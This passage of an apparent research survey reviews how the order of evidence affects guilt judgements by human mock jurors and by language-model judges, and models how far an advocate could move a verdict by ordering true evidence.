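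The regression results for the larger experiment imply these averages:

| Order of evidence | Convicted, no interim leaning | Convicted, after interim leaning | Probability of guilt, no interim leaning | Probability of guilt, after interim leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 28% | 33% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Mixed throughout | 41% | 45% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Exonerating first | 55% | 58% | 0.69 | 0.64 |

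Putting the incriminating evidence last roughly doubled the conviction rate when people gave only a final verdict. Stating a leaning halfway through did not significantly change the order effect. The smaller experiment, which compared only the incriminating-first and mixed orders, also found a recency effect on the estimated probability of guilt, but the direct effect on verdicts was not significant.

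After the incriminating half, 60 per cent of those asked leaned towards conviction, compared with 12 per cent after the exonerating half. By the end, the group that had started with the exonerating evidence was much more likely to convict. Engel and colleagues interpret this as people correcting for a one-sided start, and conclude that provisional judgements need not be a concern for legal systems. But a successful correction would have made the two groups about equally likely to convict, not reversed the difference between them. The evidence was also strong enough to justify a probability of guilt above 99.9 per cent, so hearing the exonerating evidence last left people further from the right answer.

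Frequent interim judgements may even make people less responsive to new evidence. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which people who judged a suspect more often were less likely to change their initial belief. A single pause for judgement may therefore make people more responsive to the next argument, while many pauses may hold them to their original view. Nobody has established at what point the first effect gives way to the second.

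### From ratings to verdicts

A shift in the probability of guilt does not always change the verdict. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students a case about a taxi driver's murder. They prepared four kinds of evidence (an eyewitness, hair, shoeprints and security camera footage), each in an incriminating and an exonerating version of roughly equal strength. The students rated the likelihood of guilt from 0 to 100 before the evidence, after two items and after all four.

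The researchers expected primacy, because people often cling to their initial beliefs, but they found recency. The students' ratings also let us compare three of the models of belief described earlier. The table shows predicted final ratings, using the effect of each pair of items in the first half to estimate its strength. The prior weight is 0.88 per item, the average Benjamin found in other experiments, so it was not fitted to these students' ratings.

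| Evidence | Rating after two items | Final rating | Bayes' rule | Prior weight of 0.88 | Adding form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, then exonerating | 71.2 | 42.3 | 49.2 | 43.4 | 39.1 |
| Exonerating, then incriminating | 27.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| All incriminating | 75.2 | 86.1 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| All exonerating | 24.8 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 13.6 |

The two groups with mixed evidence ended 10 points apart. Bayes' rule predicts a gap of 2 points, the prior-weight model 13 and the adding form 22. These predictions are approximate because they treat each group's average as one person's belief. Still, a mild discount on earlier evidence predicts the ratings well, unlike the strong contrast in the adding form.

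Alternating the evidence did not remove the recency effect. Students who saw incriminating and exonerating items in turn gave an average final rating of 54.6 when the last item was incriminating and 42.7 when it was exonerating. Alternation prevents either side from having a long uninterrupted run, but one side's item still comes last, and here that single item was enough to shift the ratings.

Order had no significant effect on convictions, however. Maegherman and colleagues suggest that recency may therefore have limited practical consequences. That is too reassuring, because whether order changes verdicts depends on how many judges put the likelihood of guilt close to the standard of proof. A student who convicts only when that likelihood exceeds 90 has no reason to change the verdict when it falls from 52 to 42. In the case about the company safe, though, a 15-point gap in the probability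 of guilt accompanied a 27-point gap in the conviction rate.

The students did not seem to notice the effect. When Maegherman and colleagues asked them how important each item had been to their decision, their answers did not depend on the order of the items. An institution therefore can't rely on judges to report that the last item influenced them too much.

### Experiments that favour the first word

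Several older experiments found primacy effects. According to Engel and colleagues, D. C. Pennington found in 1982 that people convicted more often when the strongest witness statements came first. In a 1969 experiment by Stone, mock jurors read the prosecution and defence cases in one order or the other, gave a tentative verdict after each, and then read a final prosecution speech. The case they read first had more influence, even though under the belief-adjustment model an interim verdict should encourage recency.

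Unlike some other early researchers, Walker, Thibaut and colleagues found significant recency in three of the four conditions of a 1972 experiment, so date alone does not explain the difference between older and newer research.

Some apparent order effects may be effects of content. Engel and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment by Insko in which each side's statement either addressed the opponent's evidence or ignored it. Recency appeared when only the second side addressed the opposing evidence, and primacy appeared when only the first side did and people knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. In both cases, the advantage went to the side that had addressed its opponent's evidence.

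Early information can also change how people interpret what follows. Wells and colleagues found in 1985 that a defendant was more likely to be acquitted if the defence made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. An opening statement gives jurors a way to understand evidence they have not yet heard. In the Netherlands and Poland, professional judges usually read a largely incriminating case file before the trial, which could have a similar effect. Maegherman and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Schünemann in which judges who received more incriminating information before a trial were more likely to convict. But those judges had different information as well as a different starting point, so the study does not isolate the effect of order.

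The medical evidence is mixed too. Bergus and colleagues found recency when physicians estimated the probability of an infection, but in 2018 Heard, Rakow and Foulsham found no order effects when people evaluated treatments. Because the tasks differed, the two findings do not directly contradict each other. The 2018 experiment followed a 2002 study by Bergus's group on presenting risks and benefits to patients. Heard and colleagues used layouts better suited to people's reading habits, and they suggested that the initial judgement in the 2002 study might have served as an anchor. If so, even asking a question before any evidence arrives could contribute to an order effect.

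Order also seems to matter less when judges receive two numbers instead of two bodies of evidence. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) asked 475 German law students to choose a prison sentence for manslaughter after reading the sentences the prosecution and defence wanted. Both demands influenced the students, but their order made no difference. The students had the demands on paper and could look back at them, as German judges can with their notes. This result does not show that the order of evidence about guilt is harmless, since everyone in the experiment agreed that the defendant was responsible.

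The order of cases may also affect an adjudicator's judgements. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that when people judged pairs of similar legal cases, their judgements depended on which case they saw first. Most participants were lay people, but the finding is still a reason to randomise the order of cases as well as the order of evidence within each case.

### Stories and coherence

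Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed a story model, in which jurors build an account of what happened and why, then choose the verdict that best matches it, rather than adding up the evidence. Jurors prefer a story that covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative. Under this model, the position of an item matters much less than whether it helps to complete the story.

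In their experiments, Pennington and Hastie kept the evidence the same but presented each side's evidence either in the order of the events or in the order in which witnesses had testified. Maegherman and colleagues report that most people convicted when the prosecution's evidence was in the order of the events, and most acquitted when the defence's evidence was. Pennington and Hastie argued that better memory for some items did not fully explain the effect, because an item that completed a story also had more influence.

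This is an order effect, but it is neither primacy nor recency. Swapping the whole prosecution case with the whole defence case would not reveal it, because each side's story stays intact. Shuffling individual items could break up one side's story and leave the other's easy to follow. A tester should therefore vary the order within each side separately from the order of the sides. In a debate, a party that can present its facts as a continuous story may have an advantage regardless of when it speaks.

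The story model can explain why Qiao and Lagnado found no significant order effect when people saw each side's evidence as a set. People who receive a full set can build a story before they answer, and a good story should be equally convincing whether it comes first or second. But by the same reasoning, Engel's participants who gave only a final judgement should have shown no recency, and they showed a lot of it.

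According to related theories, people revise their view of the evidence to fit the conclusion they are forming. Engel and colleagues tested this by having people rate the strength of similar evidence in everyday situations before they saw the criminal case. In one situation, an eyewitness was 99 per cent confident of having seen someone bring flowers for a colleague. After the verdict, participants rated the matching evidence in the criminal case. Their ratings moved towards the verdict by 4 per cent of the scale in one experiment and 5 per cent in the other.

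These shifts were about the same size in every order, so they did not explain the recency effect. In the later version of the paper, *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments*, Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) acknowledge that this kind of theory can predict either primacy or recency, depending on its details, so a designer cannot use it to predict which side benefits from speaking last.

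Grouping evidence by the side it supports can cause a different error. Lagnado and Harvey found in 2008 that when people learned that a later item was unreliable, they also lost confidence in an earlier, unrelated item. The effect depended on whether both items supported the same side and how soon the correction came. Adjudicators who learn that a witness's statement was false might therefore trust a sound laboratory report less if both had supported the prosecution.

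### What decides the direction

The results of the recent experiments on evidence of guilt all lean towards recency, but how often people gave judgements does not neatly predict the size of the effect. The last column shows how much higher people rated guilt, in points out of 100, when the incriminating evidence came last.

| Experiment | When people gave judgements | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Once, at the end | 9 |
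| Wojciechowski and colleagues | After each side | 20 |
| Qiao and Lagnado | After every item | 19 |
| Qiao and Lagnado | After each side | About 5, not significant |
| Qiao and Lagnado | After every item for one side, then once for the other | 5, not significant |
| Engel and colleagues, larger experiment | Once, at the end | 15 |
| Engel and colleagues, larger experiment | Interim leaning, then at the end | 11 |
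| Maegherman and colleagues | After every two items | 10 |

Asking for more judgements increased recency in two of the three experiments that varied the number of judgements. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found a similar pattern. Recency appeared whenever people judged after each item, but when they judged only at the end, it appeared only if they had received background information. A designer should therefore expect a risk of recency with step-by-step judgements, but should not assume that asking only at the end removes it.

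How a piece of evidence influences adjudicators may matter as much as when they see it. In a 2016 experiment by Charman and colleagues using DNA evidence and an alibi, the item people saw first changed how they evaluated the second, but the second had more effect on their overall judgement of guilt. This would reconcile many of the results. Early statements would have most influence when they change how people interpret ambiguous evidence that follows, while clear evidence would have most influence when it comes last. But nobody has tested this explanation systematically, and Charman's experiment used only two items of evidence.

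The effect of order also varies from person to person. In 1990, Kassin, Reddy and colleagues showed mock jurors ambiguous evidence, with a lawyer's explanation either before or after it. The explanation had more influence on jurors who enjoy thinking hard when it came before the evidence, and more influence on the others when it came after. On a panel with equal numbers of both, the two effects could cancel out.

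Memory probably contributes to recency effects when people judge only at the end. Costabile and Klein found in 2005 that incriminating evidence led to more convictions when it came late in a trial, apparently because jurors remembered it better. Forgetting is a less likely explanation when people can look back at a printed summary, as the Polish judges could.

The largest gap in the evidence is on long trials. Qiao and Lagnado's experiment took about nine minutes, and the Polish participants spent between 20 and 50 minutes on all six cases. These experiments cannot show whether judgements shift towards primacy over days of testimony, as the belief-adjustment model predicts for long series, or whether discussion among jurors would reduce order effects.

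## What to expect from language-model judges

Language models' judgements also change with the order of the evidence, but not all in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to later evidence when they rated guilt in criminal cases, while Google's Gemma 4 favoured the earlier of two conflicting documents. The newest models in these experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, showed little or no effect in a scientific task, but that task could not detect every kind of order effect.

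A model that compares two answers may prefer one because of its position. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 models compare pairs of answers in both orders. On average, the models picked the first position both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2 per cent. This preference matters to an institution that asks a model which side argued better. If the institution instead asks how probable it is that someone forged a report, it needs to know how the model weighs earlier and later evidence.

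### Guilt ratings in the Polish cases

Bessis and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the six criminal cases from the Polish experiment, translated into English, with the same ten-point scale of guilt. They ran 720 trials for each model and each set of instructions. Each trial was a new conversation about one case, with the order of evidence and number of ratings chosen at random. The table shows the average final ratings under the basic instructions.

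| Model | When it gave ratings | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Once, at the end | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | After each part | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, at the end | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | After each part | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both showed recency effects. GPT-4o's effect was about as large as the effect in people, whose ratings differed by 0.84 and 1.77. GPT-5.2's was roughly a quarter the size of GPT-4o's.

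GPT-5.2's recency effect may come almost entirely from the trials with an interim rating. The averages in the table are distorted because some of the six cases look far worse for the defendant than others, and random assignment gave each condition a slightly different mix of cases. The statistical tests that Bessis and colleagues report correct for this. The order effects back-calculated from those tests are about 0.1 points when GPT-5.2 rated once and 0.7 when it rated twice, compared with about 1.0 and 2.0 for GPT-4o.

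An interim rating also made GPT-4o harsher, raising its final rating whether the incriminating part came first or last. In people, it strengthened the influence of whichever part came last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier answer. But an interim rating given after only the exonerating part should usually be low, so anchoring on it should lower the final rating. Instead, the final rating rose by 1.27 points. Asking a neutral question halfway through, in place of the interim rating, would show whether the effect comes from the rating or from the extra turn in the conversation.

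Models also differ in how their own earlier verdicts affect them. Suttle and Lillis had models decide appeals without any arguments, then presented an argument for the opposite side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large reasoning budget, switched sides in 11 per cent of trials when the argument came in a new conversation, but in 55 per cent when the conversation included its earlier verdict. GPT-5.1, set to low reasoning, switched in 19 per cent without its earlier verdict and 6 per cent with it. An interim verdict could therefore make one model easier for the last speaker to persuade and another harder to persuade.

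Bessis and colleagues tried three other sets of instructions. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another told it to take its time and reason carefully, and the last also told it to be ready to justify its judgement from the details of the case. None removed the order effect. Telling the model to reason carefully reduced the effect in GPT-4o by 0.32 points, from about 1.5, but did not help GPT-5.2. Telling it to be ready to justify its judgement nearly doubled the effect in GPT-5.2, adding 0.39 points to about 0.4.

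These instructions were a weak remedy, however, because the models could answer only with a number and never wrote out the reasoning or justification. The experiment therefore does not show what effect written reasoning would have.

Bessis and colleagues repeated the basic trials with a setting that makes answers less variable, and the average ratings followed almost the same pattern, so random variation does not explain the recency effect. It is less clear whether the models favoured later evidence or evidence close to the question, since the last part was always both the latest and the closest. Adding filler text between the evidence and the question could separate the two explanations.

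### Reversing the parties in an appeal

Suttle and Lillis tested order with legal arguments. Most of their 20 judges came in pairs that used the same model at two levels of reasoning. The judges decided appeals after reading an argument for each party, one written by GPT-4o and the other by GPT-5.1, then decided them again with the order of the parties and arguments reversed. The winning party changed in 11 per cent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 per cent for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

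Some of these changes are noise. When shown no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict in a case 92 per cent of the time. Two decisions by such a judge on the same case would disagree about 8 per cent of the time if all the inconsistency came from a few cases that it decided at random, and about 15 per cent if every case were equally unstable. The table compares this range with the changes that Suttle and Lillis observed.

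| Judge | Winner changed after reversal | Change expected from noise | Party presented first won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 8–15% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 3–6% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 6–11% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 12–21% | 35% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 29–41% | 41% |
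| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% | 51% |

Noise alone could account for all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes but less than a third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This comparison is rough because the noise estimate comes from trials without arguments.

The last column would be a poor guide to reliability on its own, because the party presented first won 51 per cent of the time with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano, even though reversing the order changed the winner five times as often with GPT-5-nano. In the published table, DeepSeek-reasoner and Qwen3-8B with reasoning significantly favoured the party presented first, while five set-ups favoured the party presented second.

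These were hard cases that had split human appeal judges, so the rates are probably higher than an institution would see in ordinary work. The rates are a fair guide to close cases, where advocates have most reason to care about speaking order.

### Moving one finding among neutral ones

The biology test by Igoe and colleagues is more controlled. They varied the position of one strong experimental result among nine neutral ones, then compared each model's judgement when the strong result came first with its average judgement when that result came fourth, seventh or tenth.

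The difference is in decibans, a unit of log-odds. One deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26, which would move a judge from a probability of 0.50 to 0.56. Positive numbers in the table indicate primacy. The last column shows the probability a judge would reach with the strong result first, if the same judge would reach 0.50 with it later.

| Model | Difference in decibans | Probability with the result first |
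|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B, no written reasoning | +0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B, with written reasoning | +0.20 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable effect, and Claude Opus 5 showed slight recency. If the strong result had a likelihood ratio of 3, a prior weight of about 0.99 would produce Claude Opus 5's difference. That weight is far above the 0.20 to 0.65 that Kawada and Kellis estimated in their arithmetic task.

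Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 models from Qwen3-30B specifically for this kind of task. The classifier, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it, was the most accurate model overall but had the largest primacy effect, so an accurate judge can still be affected by order. Written reasoning moved the effect about half a deciban towards recency in Qwen3 and in a version of Ibis0 that states its probabilities in words. In that version of Ibis0, this turned slight primacy into slight recency.

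A judge could do well in this test and still fail a swap test with opposing evidence. In the adding form of the belief-adjustment model, recency comes from the contrast between opposing items. This test has no opposing items, only one strong item among nine neutral ones. The small effects here therefore do not contradict the larger ones in the criminal cases.

Igoe and colleagues presented opposing results together but averaged over both orders, because they were studying a different inconsistency. They compared a model's response to a supporting and a refuting result shown together against the sum of its responses to each one alone. The two differed by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without written reasoning. A swap test would completely miss Claude Opus 5's discrepancy, which is nearly six times the model's position effect.

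### Why the direction varies

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, found a primacy effect in Gemma 4-e4b under all ten wordings of a simple conflict. The model received two short documents, such as an official guideline recommending "Agile" and a team update recommending "Waterfall", and had to choose one of the words. Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and the word that each recommended, so a bias toward one word could not be mistaken for an order effect.

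The effect of document order varied fivefold with the documents' wording. Under the wording with the smallest effect, an otherwise undecided model would choose a document's recommendation with probability 0.54 if the document came first and 0.46 if it came second. Under the wording with the largest effect, the probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.29. The first document's advantage was larger when the documents were identical except for the recommended word. When labels and text both identified the source, a document's status as an official guideline or a recent update mattered about four times as much as its position.

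The study covered one model and 13 pairs of words, and the documents gave instructions rather than evidence about a fact. It still shows that an auditor cannot assume that order effects measured with one template apply to another.

The placement of instructions can reverse an order effect. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image or a recording along with a text that contradicted it. They reran an earlier test in which the task instructions and a warning about the text moved with the text. In that test, putting the image last made Qwen2.5-VL-3B follow the image 28.6 percentage points less often. When they fixed the instructions and the warning before both sources, putting the image last made the same model follow it 9.5 points more often.

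With the instructions fixed, putting the image or recording last increased its influence in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 9.8 to 28.1 points. The six models were fairly small, including Pixtral-12B and Phi-4 Multimodal. At least 89 per cent of the order effect remained when the researchers told the vision models to trust the image in a conflict. When they instead swapped the order of two conflicting texts, the effect ranged from 11.4 points in one direction to 55.6 in the other.

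Several features could therefore explain why the order effects differ in direction. Bessis and colleagues suggest that later statements in ordinary writing often update or conclude earlier ones, so a model trained on it may learn to give them more weight. This explanation fits a case summary better than two nearly identical documents, where the second may look like a repetition. Written reasoning moved Igoe's models away from primacy, and changing the position of the instructions reversed the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. None of these experiments varied all the features in the same model, so their relative importance is unknown. A designer should test the exact model, instructions and document format that the adjudication will use.

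### Judging many items in one conversation

Institutions sometimes put many cases through one conversation to save money, so a model's earlier verdicts can affect its later ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 84,088 requests to 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes or no to questions about whether code was ready for use, an online comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly divided.

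On average, the earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points. The standardised effect was more than twice as large for items on which a model had given mixed answers in new conversations. Earlier "no" answers had about 1.5 times as much influence as earlier "yes" answers, and even a history split equally between the two made "no" more likely. The effects in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about average for the 12 models, while the effect in the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano was twice as large.

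Five earlier answers shifted the model's judgments as much as 50 did, and five one-sided answers had the same effect wherever they came in a conversation of 50, so the shift is not a recency effect. It resembles a change in the model's standard for saying yes, which affects every case after a run of rejections.

The size and direction of the effect are both open to question. Temkit could not extract a clear yes or no from 7 per cent of the responses, and counting all of these against the effect would almost eliminate it. A negative bias score also means a shift away from the earlier answers in the written definition, but a shift towards them in the results. Anyone relying on the direction should check it against the released data.

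### Does causal masking make order effects unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that order effects follow from the way language models process text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and builds a representation of each token using information from other tokens. Under causal masking, a token's representation can draw only on that token and earlier ones. When a model reads two items of evidence, its representation of the second can therefore draw on the first, but not the reverse.

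This gives a good reason to expect some dependence on order. Wu and colleagues go further and claim to prove that primacy is unavoidable. They start by adding up all the attention that each token receives. In a text of three tokens where every token divides its attention equally among those available to it, the totals are:

- The first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83.
- The second receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83.
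- The third receives 1/3 = 0.33.

They conclude that earlier tokens always have an advantage. Their proof uses three assumptions:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token pays some attention to an earlier one.
- The model uses causal masking.
- The model's output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

The assumptions about attention do not guarantee that earlier tokens receive more of it in total. If each of the first two tokens attends only to itself and the third attends only to the second, the second token receives a total of 2 and the first only 1, even though these weights satisfy the assumptions. The proof works if each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, but real models can learn to concentrate attention on recent text.

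Wu and colleagues' main theorem is that some rearrangement of some input changes the probability of some output. This adds very little to their third assumption, which is that position affects the output. A masked model in which the final token averages all the earlier ones would give the same answer in any order. They exclude such a model by assumption, so they have not shown that masking causes the output to depend on order.

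The theorem also covers any rearrangement of tokens, including one that turns "the clerk accused the inspector" into "the inspector accused the clerk". A judge should respond differently to those two sentences. The order effect that matters in adjudication is a change in the verdict when whole items of evidence are swapped, and a model could be sensitive to word order without showing this effect.

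The theorem also does not establish the direction or minimum size of the bias. Wu and colleagues define primacy bias as any difference between the outputs for a text and its reversal, so a strong recency effect would count as primacy bias, and so would a difference of one in a billion. The recency effects in GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are further evidence that generating text from left to right does not force a model to favour early information.

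A second theorem concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. According to the theorem, the output must always contain some information about an earlier anchor. Wu and colleagues estimate the minimum for a typical model, only as an order of magnitude, at 32 layers × 0.05 average attention × 2 = 3.2 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. This cannot be a minimum for verdicts, since a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats.

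The third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, so exact averaging is impractical, but averaging over a random sample of orders takes far less computation. By Wu and colleagues' formula, 2,500 runs would bring the typical error down to 0.01 even in the worst case. If the probabilities for different orders had a standard deviation of 0.05, 25 runs would be enough. The theorem applies only to averaging and does not rule out training a model to ignore the order of the items.

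Wu and colleagues tested their theory on 12 older models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, by placing an irrelevant number in one of eight positions before a question. As they predicted, the number had less influence in later positions. But the tests measured anchoring, not how a model combines several pieces of real evidence, so they do not show how large an order effect to expect in adjudication.

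### Irrelevant text and confidence

Irrelevant text could make a model less sure of the same answer, as dilution would, or lead it to a wrong answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured accuracy and stated confidence in *From Evidence to Belief*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, either with no supporting text or with text that belonged to a different question. Each cell shows the result without the irrelevant text, then the result with it.

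| Model | Questions | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Science | 0.925, 0.861 | 0.73, 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.915, 0.878 | 0.94, 0.935 |
| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 0.924, 0.890 | 0.24, 0.195 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Science | 0.851, 0.714 | 0.67, 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Trivia | 0.827, 0.690 | 0.846, 0.698 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Arithmetic | 0.740, 0.765 | 0.078, 0.066 |

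GPT-4o's trivia results look most like dilution. Its confidence fell by nearly 4 percentage points, but it got only one more question wrong out of 200. GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on science and trivia fell by about 14 points, but so did its accuracy, which means the irrelevant text was causing errors.

Lower confidence sometimes helped. GPT-4o was much too confident about science, and the irrelevant text reduced the gap between its confidence and accuracy from about 20 points to 16. Sanborn and colleagues found something similar in people.

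This is not quite a test of dilution in adjudication, because the models had no relevant text in either condition. The irrelevant text was competing with what they had learned in training, not with evidence in the case. The models also rated their confidence in their own answer, and that answer could change between conditions. Igoe and colleagues, who asked newer models about one fixed hypothesis at a time, come closer. In their biology task, inconclusive results changed the average judgement only slightly in every model, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. Small changes could still add up if a debater supplied many such results.

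Irrelevant text seems to do more harm when it resembles the relevant text. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence says that 20 years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The answer is still 24, but the added sentence mentions Claire and Jessica and gives an age relationship that a model could try to use in the calculation.

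Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to problems and tested Codex and GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models, on them. No prompting method solved more than 18 per cent of the problems it could originally solve when it had to succeed with every kind of added sentence. This standard is strict, because one failure among many versions of a problem counts against the model. Accuracy depended on how much the added sentence overlapped with the wording of the problem, but the size of the added number made little difference. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information helped.

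Text on a completely different subject is easier to ignore, but it can still cause errors. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, padded 100 multiple-choice law questions with descriptions of beautiful scenery. They chose scenery because nobody could mistake it for a legal fact, and they expected padding closer to the subject to do more damage. Accuracy generally fell for GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, whether the scenery surrounded the question or came between its sentences. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, and the same change to the questions sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's.

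Newer models may also struggle with on-topic evidence that has little bearing on the question. In one part of Igoe and colleagues' experiment, the hypothesis was that a genetic variant affected a particular trait. Every model gave too much weight to indirect findings about the same variant, compared with expert biologists' ranking of relevance. In the forgery case, a similar distraction might be a true statement about the inspector's signature on another document, which would be harder to dismiss than a remark about the weather.

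## How far true statements alone can move a verdict

An institution that relies on a verdict may want to know how far a skilful advocate could have moved it without lying. In the worst case considered here, the judge hears every item in a fixed pool of evidence, and every item is true. The advocate controls only the order of the items, the irrelevant facts around them, and how finely to divide each one.

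The calculations below use the prior-weight model. The judge starts at even odds and has a prior weight of 0.8, which means keeping 80 per cent of the existing log-odds each time a new item arrives. The average weight in Benjamin's review is 0.88, so this judge discounts earlier evidence somewhat more than average. The items are independent, and the judge recognises when a statement repeats an earlier one.

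### When one side controls the order

Suppose the pool about the forged inspection report has four items, with log-odds weights of +2, +1, −1 and −2, where positive weights favour forgery. The weights add up to zero, so a Bayesian judge who starts at 0.50 also ends at 0.50, whatever the order of the items.

For a judge with a prior weight of 0.8, the last item counts in full, the third at 0.8 of its weight, the second at 0.64 and the first at 0.512. An advocate arguing for forgery should therefore start with the most damaging item and finish with the most helpful one:

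final log-odds = 0.512 × (−2) + 0.64 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1.14

That is a probability of 0.76. An advocate for the other side would reverse the order and get 0.24. With a prior weight of 0.88, the range would be 0.32 to 0.68.

Across all 24 possible orders of these items, the judge's final probability is on average 13 points away from 0.50, compared with 26 points for the worst order. Experiments that shuffle the evidence can therefore badly underestimate what an advocate could achieve by choosing the order.

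*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested language models on medical diagnosis and found that reordering the evidence changed 29.0 to 52.9 per cent of final outcomes. But some models gave a diagnosis before receiving all the shuffled evidence, so they were not judging the same evidence in both orders. When a model received all the evidence in both orders, the final outcomes differed in 6.2 to 20.6 per cent of comparisons, excluding one model that rarely received it all.

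Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, gave language models the evidence for each of 3,059 questions in 16 orders. The average spread of a model's probabilities across orders grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pieces of evidence, so each doubling added about the same amount.

Chlon and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the average difference between two random orders. For each item, they add up the most that each one-place move could change the log-odds. They sum these totals across all items and divide by four, because a change of 1 in log-odds changes a probability by at most 0.25. For the four-item pool, the ceiling is above 0.7, which is too loose to be useful because even the best and worst orders are only 0.51 apart.

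### When the sides take turns

Usually neither side controls the whole order. If the sides alternate, each one has fixed speaking slots and can only choose which of its own items goes in which slot. In this model, an item's final influence depends on its slot and not on what the opponent says, so each side should save its stronger item for its later slot, whatever the other side does. If the side arguing for forgery speaks last, the order is −1, +1, −2, +2:

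final log-odds = 0.512 × (−1) + 0.64 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = 0.53

The judge ends at 0.63 if one side speaks last and at 0.37 if the other does. Alternation narrows the range from 0.24–0.76 to 0.37–0.63, but the last speaker keeps an advantage. Even a last speaker who mistakenly uses the stronger item first ends slightly ahead, at 0.54.

Letting each side present its whole case at once gives much less protection. If the side arguing for forgery goes second and each side presents its stronger item last, the judge ends at 0.73, almost as high as if that side had chosen the entire order.

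The difference between alternation and full control grows with the size of the pool. The next table shows the highest probability of forgery that the side arguing for it can reach, assuming that side speaks last when the sides alternate. Each pool has equal numbers of items worth +1 and −1, so the correct answer is always 0.50.

| Items on each side | One side controls the order | The sides alternate |
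|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

With ten items on each side, an advocate in full control can make a balanced case look almost certain. After hearing ten favourable items in a row, the judge retains only 11 per cent of the log-odds from the earlier opposing items. Alternating the two sides' items prevents such a run, so the last speaker's advantage levels off at about 0.64.

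Speaking last can help even when the judge is perfectly rational. In *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021) analyse a game in which witnesses cannot lie and each side chooses which witnesses to call from the same pool. They prove that a litigant may prefer to go second but never prefers to go first.

In one example, the prosecution sometimes has a witness who proves guilt. If the defence goes first and calls only an inconclusive witness, the prosecution can withhold its conclusive one. The judge then cannot distinguish this case from one in which the defendant is innocent and only the inconclusive witness is available. If guilt is more likely, the judge convicts in both cases, so the prosecution wins against the innocent defendant, a case it would have lost if the judge had known which witnesses existed.

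The second speaker has an advantage in that game because they see the opponent's choice before deciding what to leave out. This advantage disappears if the judge hears the whole pool. The advantage in the prior-weight model remains, so a rule requiring disclosure of all evidence would remove only one of the two reasons to want the last word.

### Adding neutral facts

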